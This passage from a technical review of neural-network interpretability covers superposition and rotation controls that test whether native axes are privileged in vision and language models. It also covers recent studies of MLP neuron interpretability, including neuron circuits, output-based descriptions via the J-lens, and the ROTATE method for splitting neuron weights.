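Superposition also affects methods that don't depend on the axes. If we turn the pentagon so that feature 1 lies along the first axis and then set that coordinate to zero, feature 1 disappears, but the readings for its two neighbours also fall from 1 to 0.90, and those for the other two features fall to 0.35. Removing the direction of feature 1 at any other orientation would reduce the readings by the same amounts, because the overlaps between features are the same. If the five features were perpendicular in a larger space, removing one direction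 would leave the readings for the other four unchanged.

Superposition also affects comparisons between networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analysed centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that rotation does not change. For two networks that store the same 1,000 features along independent random directions in 100 dimensions, their formula gives a similarity of only about 0.09.

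A rotation can still seem to work if a researcher tests it on too narrow a set of inputs. In one toy model with 10 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues used two sets of 10 features, and the features within each set always occurred together. The network stored each set along 10 nearly perpendicular directions. A researcher who tested only inputs from the first set could find a rotation that gave almost every feature its own axis. Inputs from the second set would activate the same 10 axes, and the labels would be wrong.

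## Rotation tests of whether native axes carry meaning

A coordinate that tracks formality is evidence of a special axis only if arbitrary axes track formality less well. Researchers check this with a rotation control, in which they repeat the analysis after rotating the activations. The results depend heavily on the type of network, and some studies that seem to contradict each other used different baselines.

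### How the control works

Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The researcher also needs a score s(X) for how well single columns match some target. For example, s(X) could be the highest correlation between any column and a formality rating. The full control has three steps:

1. Compute s(X) in the native basis.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix Q, compute s(XQ), and repeat with several other draws.
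3. Search for the rotation Q* that gives the highest score, and compute s(XQ*) on inputs that the search didn't use.

The rotation applies only to the recorded numbers, so the network doesn't change. Elhage and colleagues' kurtosis test consisted of the first two steps.

The second step has to repeat the whole analysis, including any selection of the best coordinate. In 1,024 dimensions, the best of 1,024 random axes has a cosine of about 0.11 with a given feature's direction, compared with about 0.03 for a typical axis. Comparing the best native coordinate with one random direction will therefore show a large advantage for the native coordinate even if the native axes are arbitrary.

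| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All three scores are about equal | The choice of axes makes no difference for this target, perhaps because the network doesn't represent it along any direction |
| Native equals random, and the best rotation scores higher | The target has a direction, but the native axes are no closer to it than chance |
| Native lies between random and the best rotation | The native axes are partly aligned with the target |
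| Native equals the best rotation, and random scores lower | The target lies along native axes |

If a network stores formality and tone on separate axes of a two-dimensional space, the highest correlation between any one axis and formality is 1 in the native basis, 0.90 on average in a random basis, and 1 in the best basis. If it stores them at 45 degrees to the axes, the native-basis correlation is 0.71, which is below the random average because 45 degrees is the worst angle in two dimensions.

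The best-rotation score is an upper bound, and how informative it is depends on the number of target features. With one target, the search only has to turn one axis towards the best direction, so the bound is roughly the score of a linear probe, which we would expect to beat every single coordinate. The bound is more informative with many targets, because the axes have to match all of them while staying perpendicular to each other.

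### Early tests on vision networks and BERT

In an early test of this kind, in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a unit in a vision network with the images that scored highest along a random direction. The images in each set seemed to share some visible property, so the researchers concluded that single units were no easier to interpret than random directions.

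*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion by a stricter method. Bau and colleagues measured how much the image regions that activated a unit overlapped with regions that people had labelled with a concept, rather than judging images by eye. The further they rotated the layer's activations, the fewer concepts had a matching unit. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, so the loss came from the change of axes.

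The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Inputs at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other, because similar inputs have similar activations. A person who looks only at those inputs can usually find a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated a unit of BERT suggested a clear concept, but a different set of texts suggested a different concept for the same unit. Random directions also appeared to have meanings. Lists of top examples are therefore weak evidence for special axes unless the researcher produces the same lists for rotated axes. (Later studies have applied random-direction baselines to MLP neurons too.)

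Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, applied rotations inside a working network instead of to recorded activations. They took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze the rotated layer and retrained the layers after it. Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy. When they repeated this layer by layer, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

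This confirms that the nonlinearity makes the axes matter to the computation. Different networks can still use different axes, and Brown and colleagues found that networks from different random seeds did. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one to make the paired responses as similar as possible. The match was far from perfect, and widening the networks by a factor of up to 32 hardly changed it. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did.

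An untrained network is a different baseline from a rotated one. Neurons with random weights can correlate across networks because they respond to broad properties of an image, such as brightness. Training could replace these responses with more varied ones, which would lower the match between networks even if the new responses lay along special axes. A test for special axes would have to rotate the trained network's activations and check whether the match got worse.

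Brown and colleagues also found an easy way to give two networks similar axes. When they reused the first network's first two blocks in the second network and trained only the rest, the axes in later layers matched considerably better, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

### Testing residual coordinates in 12 language models

de Varda and colleagues carried out all three steps of the control on the residual streams of 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three of these were Mamba models, which use a different architecture from the transformer.

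Their targets were the residual coordinates of other models, the responses of small regions of the human brain (voxels) to sentences, and linguistic features. For each target, they found the coordinate that correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively, on a training set of inputs. They then measured that pair's correlation on held-out inputs and averaged over all targets. Holding out data matters because the strongest of a thousand correlations on a small sample is partly due to luck.

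They drew 10 random rotations and applied each in 10 equal stages. The score fell as the rotation grew, as expected if the native axes are special. To find the highest-scoring rotation, they wrote Q = exp(S), where S is a matrix with Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a rotation, so ordinary gradient descent can search over S freely. The search started from the native basis and could have stopped at a local optimum, so the highest achievable score may be higher than the one they report.

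The comparison between models used 627 sentences and matched Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 (95 percent interval 0.016 to 0.027) was small but positive in all 12 pairs. Those pairs all share one model, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. The two Pythia-160M runs matched better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

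The score can stay high after rotation if a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Every rotated axis then includes some of each direction, and so correlates with any other model that has similar dominant directions. Most of the 0.27 therefore reflects geometry that the models share, and only about 0.02 depends on the axes.

For the brain comparison, nine people read the same sentences in a scanner. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlations are low partly because the brain data is noisy. A chosen voxel's responses to the same sentences correlated at only about 0.1 between two sessions. The result in the second experiment became marginal when de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations as matches. They traced this to the later layers of one GPT-2 model,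 where all the coordinates share a dominant direction with the same sign.

The features ranged from word endings to emotional tone:

| Feature | Native score minus rotated score | Models with a positive difference | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct category ("caterpillars, and other insects", not "gems") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
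| Sensory ratings of words (sight, touch, taste and so on) | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native basis scored well below the best rotation on every feature and in every model. The search had found a different rotation for each feature, whereas the native basis has to serve them all, so de Varda and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to all 16 feature tasks. The scores changed by at most 0.015. Sharing one rotation is less demanding than it sounds, because the tasks contain 23 separate targets and a space with hundreds of dimensions can easily fit 23 perpendicular axes.

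The gap was smaller for the brain data. With all language-responsive voxels included, the scores for randomly rotated axes, native axes and the best rotation were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native score was about a third of the way from the random score to the best one.

De Varda and colleagues found that the average difference was positive for all eight targets at each of the four depths they checked, and statistically significant in 28 of the 32 cases. Among the 12 types of grammatical contrast, the difference seemed larger for those that involve word forms, such as agreement and irregular verbs, than for those that involve only sentence structure.

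### The effect of tokens with huge values

de Varda and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence but left out the first token, as well as the last if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had norms orders of magnitude larger than the others, and including them inflated the results.

This could happen if, for example, the first token always had the value 2,500 in one of 4,096 coordinates, while other values were around 1. Averaging over a 7-token sentence gives 357 in that coordinate, and averaging over an 18-token sentence gives 139. In the native basis, that coordinate tracks sentence length and the other 4,095 are unaffected. A rotation that spreads the large value evenly adds or subtracts 5.6 in every coordinate for the short sentence and 2.2 for the long one. Sentence length then dominates every coordinate, so the rotated coordinates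 match another model's ordinary coordinates poorly.

The native basis would then score much better than the rotated one because of a single outlier, even if no other axis were special. Standardising each coordinate before the rotation would reduce the problem, but standardising afterwards would not, because the rotation would already have spread the outlier across every coordinate. Anyone who runs a rotation control on a language model should therefore report the result with and without the extreme tokens.

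### Sparser readouts and growth during training

de Varda and colleagues also asked whether a linear readout of a feature depends on fewer coordinates in the native basis. They fitted a linear probe for each feature and computed the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few coordinates carry most of the weight. In every model the readouts were sparser in the native basis than in random rotations.

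The researchers suggest that sparse readouts limit interference between features, but they did not test this. They also fitted the probe themselves, so its sparsity doesn't show that the model's later layers read from the same few coordinates. Finding out would require examining or altering the weights of those layers.

The preference for native axes is mainly learned. One experiment compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. Before training, the native basis had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not distinguishable from zero. By the end, the advantage was 0.014, and most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens.

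Adam is a plausible cause. de Varda and colleagues also propose that residual coordinates inherit their responses from MLP neurons. If a coordinate gets most of its value from a few neurons, it will respond to roughly the same inputs as they do. Different models could then have similar residual coordinates because they have similar neurons. They leave testing this to future work, which could check whether the best-matched coordinates get most of their value from well-matched neurons.

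### Why vision networks seem more axis-aligned

The matching method comes from Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found axes that were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain areas and networks that process the same sense. They also found that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed downstream. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native bases of sensory brain areas and of vision and hearing networks are much closer to the best rotation than those of language models.

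*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that the brain's axes for faces, places and food reflect the biological importance of those categories. Evolution may not be a sufficient explanation, because Khosla and colleagues also found consistent axes in artificial networks, which have no biological needs.

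de Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require each unit to take part in more functions than vision does. There is a simpler possibility. Convolutional networks normally apply a nonlinearity to each unit, while de Varda and colleagues measured residual coordinates, which have none. The comparison therefore changes both the type of data and the type of axis. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the two explanations. If those neurons came as close to the best rotation as vision units do, language itself would not be the reason for the difference.

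### Whether independent models differ by a random rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict the finding of shared axes. McCann took pairs of models from a set of nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds and found the rotation R that best maps one model's residual activations onto the other's. McCann concluded that R is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. If R were exactly uniformly random, coordinates in one model could match those in another only by chance.

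The main evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which would be zero if the models used the same axes in the same order. For any rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so with 512 coordinates the expected distance is √1,024 = 32.00. The average that McCann measured was 31.99.

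However, this test can't distinguish a random rotation from a shuffle of the axes. If two models had exactly the same axes in a different order, R would be a permutation matrix, whose trace is the number of coordinates that keep their place. In a random shuffle this number averages 1, which gives a distance of √1,022, or 31.97. That is within the range McCann observed. Comparing single coordinates, as de Varda and colleagues did, would still match every coordinate perfectly.

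McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference. But the comparison would probably give the same result if R only permuted the coordinates, because the eigenvalues of permutations and random rotations both lie almost evenly around a circle. In a permutation, each cycle of L coordinates contributes L evenly spaced eigenvalues.

The models clearly don't share a set of axes in a different order. When McCann looked for the permutation closest to R, the distance fell only to 29.6. This implies that the entries of R for matched coordinates average about 0.14, whereas an exact shuffle would give 1. Chance would give nearly as much, since the largest of 512 random entries has a size of about 0.14.

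R is close to random, but this result is compatible with the slight preference for the native basis that de Varda and colleagues found. In their Pythia models, some smaller and some larger than McCann's, the native basis improved the average correlation by only 0.009 to 0.017. If the matched entries of R were larger by 0.014 on average, the distance to the closest permutation would fall from 29.6 to roughly 29.4. Detecting that change would require running the same matching procedure on simulated random rotations and comparing the distances precisely.

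Both imply that a list of residual coordinates from one model is practically useless in another with a different seed. The axes are more stable within one training run. McCann measured a distance of 16.8 from the identity between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, so an axis and its counterpart at the later step had an average cosine of about 0.72.

### Whether the features are the same after rotation

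McCann also claims that the models have the same features once corrected for R. Part of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. A model's autoencoder usually did worse on another seed's activations than predicting the average activation would. After those activations were rotated by R, it explained 85 to 99 percent of their variance.

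That isn't strong evidence of shared features, because noise can score just as well. In a smaller transformer trained to check brackets, random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94 to 98 percent, and rotated activations from another seed scored about 98 to 99 percent. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct almost any data whose variance lies along the right directions.

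A better test is whether each latent, or dictionary unit, is active on the same inputs in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation reveals a correspondence, but many latents still behave differently.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which should have turned the dictionary along with the activations. Autoencoders trained separately on two seeds had dictionary directions with an average best cosine above 0.9, with no correction for R. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann takes the high value as a sign that dictionary similarity is a misleading measure of shared features. If the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept much of that starting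 point, the high value could also reflect their initialisation rather than the language models.

### What similarity scores can miss

Rotation-invariant scores such as Procrustes distance cannot detect special axes. Khosla and Williams illustrated this with the image classifier AlexNet, whose first-layer filters visibly detect edges at various angles. A random rotation turns these filters into mixtures of many edges. Only their soft matching distance, which pairs individual units, distinguishes the mixtures from the original filters.

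The two types of score can move in opposite directions. De Varda and colleagues also tracked representational similarity analysis, a rotation-invariant measure that compares how far apart two networks place the same pairs of inputs. In the two largest Pythia models, this measure rose throughout training, which on its own would suggest steady convergence, but the match between single coordinates peaked within the first few thousand steps, then fell and only partly recovered.

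Scores based on single units have the opposite weakness, because superposition can lower them even when two networks represent the same features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show that if each unit in one network responds to a single feature and each unit in the other responds equally to n independent features, the best possible correlation between two units is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one pairs them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), the best-matched units share one feature and correlate at 0.5.

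Longon and colleagues tested this with small networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different seeds mixed the same features differently, and almost no neuron had a match score above 0.5. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared latents instead of neurons. The match score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks stored different features.

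In image classifiers, the latents matched better than the original units in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer has less superposition to undo, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder might create new similarities rather than reveal hidden ones, since no one knows the true features of a real network.

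A correlation of 0.27 between two language models' coordinates is therefore not evidence that the models represent mostly different things. Even the best rotation can't undo superposition. The ceiling in a rotation control applies only to perpendicular axes, so a larger dictionary might exceed it.

Superposition also affects rotation-invariant scores. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that shared all or only some of their features, and compressed the features by different amounts. Some pairs with partly different features scored higher than a pair with identical features, because that pair's features were more heavily compressed.

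### Directions defined by the model's prediction

A direction can also be special because of its role in the computation, regardless of the native axes. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes the unembedding vector of the token the model currently predicts. If a model is about to output "Paris", the special direction is the vector used to score "Paris". This direction changes with every prediction and rotates along with the residual stream.

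Guda removed this direction from the activations of 18 models and sorted the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them across prompts. In 10 of the models, Guda then scrambled some of these directions while the model generated text. Scrambling the few directions with the most variance changed the first token for 64 percent of prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left several tokens unchanged, and scrambling 12 random directions had no effect until about the 23rd token on average.

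These experiments show that high-variance directions strongly affect the output, but they don't establish that the predicted token's direction organises the other directions. That direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, which Guda considers striking. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so this one is only slightly closer to those axes than a random direction would typically be. Removing a direction nearly perpendicular to the main axes should barely change them, so the groups that Guda scrambled are probably close to those an ordinary principal component analysis would find.

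Guda measured how tightly activations cluster locally and found that this changes steadily from high-variance to low-variance directions. An ordinary principal component analysis, run for comparison, reproduced about 80 percent of this trend on the simplest prompts but only 46 percent on the most varied. The natural control, analogous to a random rotation, would be to repeat the analysis with another token's direction in place of the predicted token's. Guda lists this among the tests still to do.

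## How interpretable single MLP neurons are

The rotation tests on language models covered residual coordinates. The axes of MLP neurons matter to the computation, but a neuron still may not respond to anything a person could name. Fewer researchers have tested the separate question of whether neurons are easier to describe than other directions in the same layer.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

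In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer language model were on a scale from 0 to 14. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used language models to explain the neurons of other language models. By its most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable.

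*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that turned researchers away from neurons. Single neurons activate on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons at once. Most tools built since then use learned features or directions in the residual stream.

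By late 2026, several groups had gone back to studying neurons and reported far better results, but the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. The early studies used older models and mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. The recent ones use current models, concentrate on strong activations, and often examine what a neuron contributes to the output. The rise from 1.7 percent to around 90 percent therefore reflects changes in both the models and the question being studied.

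### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most of the recent work concerns gated neurons. For a residual stream vector x, such a neuron has the activation

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are two learned weight vectors. The MLP block then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of W_out. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that stays close to its input when the input is large and positive, and never falls below about −0.28.

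The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can have either sign. If g·x is 3, the gate is about 2.86. When u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the block adds 5.7w to the stream. When u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the block adds −5.7w. The two signs can occur on quite different inputs, so researchers often describe them separately and call each one a pole of the neuron.

### Circuits made of neurons

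In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. They used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure m is the difference between the two verbs' scores.

A circuit is a subset of the model's units that is supposed to perform the task. To test one, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average value and computed

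faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains all the relevant units, this should bring m close to its value for nothing.

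Earlier comparisons found that circuits of neurons needed many more units than circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with two changes.

One change, reading the activations before W_out instead of after it, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had used the MLP block's outputs as its "neurons", with one output per residual coordinate. If a single neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, its output vector has nonzero entries in nearly all of the 4,096 residual coordinates, so a circuit made of those coordinates needs many of them to preserve that neuron's contribution.

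Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the units. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting input ("The parent") to its value on the original. It measures how strongly m responds at each step, then multiplies the average response by the total change in activation. They found this method noisy and replaced it with RelP, which treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants while tracing credit backward through the network. For SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), for instance, it holds σ(z) fixed.

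RelP also corrects a double count in gated neurons, which multiply two factors. If the factors are 3 and 2, the product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients, which brings the total back to 6.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, which is roughly the number of units the SAE circuits required. The approximations in RelP affected only the choice of neurons, because all the tests ran on the original model. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

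Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals and one for saying "Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top prediction in the expected way for every group except the one for the concept of a state. Changing a single neuron in the group for saying a capital was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good causal evidence for the neurons they selected, but it doesn't explain what the other 234 do. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

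### Whether most neurons have one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These figures count poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have a single function at each pole, and the two functions could still differ. Saying that "90 percent of neurons do one thing" would therefore overstate the result. This doesn't prevent us from interpreting the network, since the sign of the activation identifies the pole.

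Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", the branching during training that turned a detector of "iy" into one that also responds to "do it yourself". Each new branch grows from something the neuron already detects, whereas superposition would make the pairings of features nearly arbitrary. The two explanations predict different intermediate stages of training, and Cammarata reports finding branching in every case examined so far.

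The estimate depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the weak activations count, the neuron could have one broad job or several related ones. An automated tool also listed "unrelated" jobs for this neuron, but many of them turned out to come from places where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata concedes that the estimate also varies with the depth of the layer and the threshold for weak activations, and treats it as a rough guide.

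The opposite error is also possible, because a looser standard for "related" makes it harder to find a neuron that fails. The best protection is to use the proposed connection to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs, then test that prediction.

Cammarata also reinterprets the vision examples that first persuaded researchers of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of unrelated neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination, so it isn't a stored car feature. Ordinary generalization can explain why the dog neurons respond to parts of cars. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

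The same network had a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This explanation is testable, because a V in a picture without cats or cars should also activate the neuron.

Many late neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. After changes that help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused single neurons to mix concepts, one would expect many mixed neurons in the smallest versions, but their neurons covered coarser concepts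 instead.

The same summary quotes two researchers who are less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with 90 percent of poles having one function, because someone can describe each part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together.

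MLP neurons could also be fairly free of superposition even if the residual stream is heavily compressed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this is the likely arrangement in a well-trained model that is using its full capacity. The stream needs compression much more because all the layers share it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while the 32 layers have 458,752 neurons in total. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents also found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This suggests that the MLP layers aren't short of space, if the method found every subcomponent.

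### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. Weak activations had been one of the main obstacles to describing neurons because they occur on so many kinds of input. If the model barely depends on them, a description can reasonably focus on the extreme ones.

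To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones it affected. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes", so two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all their influence. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

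AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. **Detection.** A judge model received a description and had to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its accuracy was 95 percent when the alternatives were random text.
2. **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description. Switching the neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse, and putting the simulated activations in its place recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be restored. This test covered the high-activation range.
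3. **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests to pass. If a neuron responded only to shipwrecks, the vaguer description "ships" would still distinguish its inputs from random text, since most random text doesn't mention ships. Passages about ships that didn't sink would be a harder test. Simulation is more informative because it measures whether the errors in a description matter for the model's behavior. Input synthesis is a good check for explanations that fit only the examples they came from, but a text can activate a neuron strongly without covering everything else the neuron responds to.

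### What a neuron writes

Most early studies described a neuron by its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream. This vector is a multiple of the neuron's output weight vector, w, whatever the input. This is also why they try neurons as ready-made detectors and steering vectors.

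To interpret w they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the computation as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer moves. The average response over many positions and texts is a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying by the unembedding W_U turns the response into a score for each token:

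scores = W_U J w

The highest scores show which tokens the neuron tends to promote when its activation is positive. For a negative activation, the signs are reversed.

Rotating the whole residual stream leaves this product unchanged, so the scores don't depend on the stream's basis. The neuron's index selects w, which is a direction in the stream and need not be close to any of the stream's coordinate axes.

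An older approach multiplies w directly by W_U, which amounts to assuming that J is the identity and later layers pass the vector on unchanged. The J-lens accounts only for the average effect of later layers, so if a neuron promoted a token in half of all contexts and suppressed it equally in the other half, the two effects would cancel. The average can also be noisy, because some positions contribute very noisy gradients, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates*. They developed a version that computes a separate J for each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters with poor readouts.

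Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron with puzzling inputs can contribute a single concept. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it contributes "John" in both. An automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention "John". The neuron contributes "John" through its negative pole, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

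This neuron has a single function if described by its output, although it helps recall two separate facts. Its output explains why the two prompts activate the same neuron, but someone who wanted to remove the fact about the password cracker would need to know that the neuron also helps recall the one about the Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap next moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether they had the same effect there. Across most layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. They call this writing in an approximately fixed basis. The result concerns directions rather than residual coordinates, because rotating the entire stream would change every coordinate of w without affecting the test. It would be surprising if each layer used unrelated directions, since the skip connections carry what one layer writes to all later layers. The earlier evidence of changing representations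 came partly from studies of the whole stream, whose contents can change as layers add to it even if the meaning of each added vector stays the same.

Researchers have also intervened on neurons to study how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which confirms the older view that facts are distributed. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. For example, when a model recalls that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, neurons for Texas, capitals and words like "Austin" might each supply part of the answer. A distributed fact can therefore still be interpretable, but interpreting it requires finding all the paths that contribute.

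### Splitting one neuron into several channels

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the neuron but divide its weights into smaller parts. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text and never runs the model.

One statistical clue that a neuron represents a single concept is the kurtosis of its effects on the vocabulary. Multiplying the neuron's weight vector by the unembedding gives a score for every token. These scores have high kurtosis if the neuron strongly affects a small group of tokens and has little effect on the rest. A set of neurons already known to represent single concepts had unusually high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron in this set was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B it was at the 95th. The kurtosis rises sharply early in training, so it isn't just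 an artifact of the vocabulary.

ROTATE searches for directions v near the weight vector w whose token scores have high kurtosis. It minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ sets the balance between a sharp readout and closeness to the original neuron. Each v comes from an orthogonal matrix applied to w. The method uses a reflection rather than a true rotation, which is enough because a reflection can carry w to any other vector of the same length. After finding one direction, or "channel", the method masks the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and searches again. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 such searches for each weight vector.

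To test the channels, they had a language model write examples that matched a channel's description and others that didn't. They counted the channel as faithful if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly. They also measured completeness, which is how well the channels together explain the neuron's range of activations:

| Model and layer | ROTATE faithfulness | Best SAE baseline | Chance | ROTATE completeness | Best SAE baseline |
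|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
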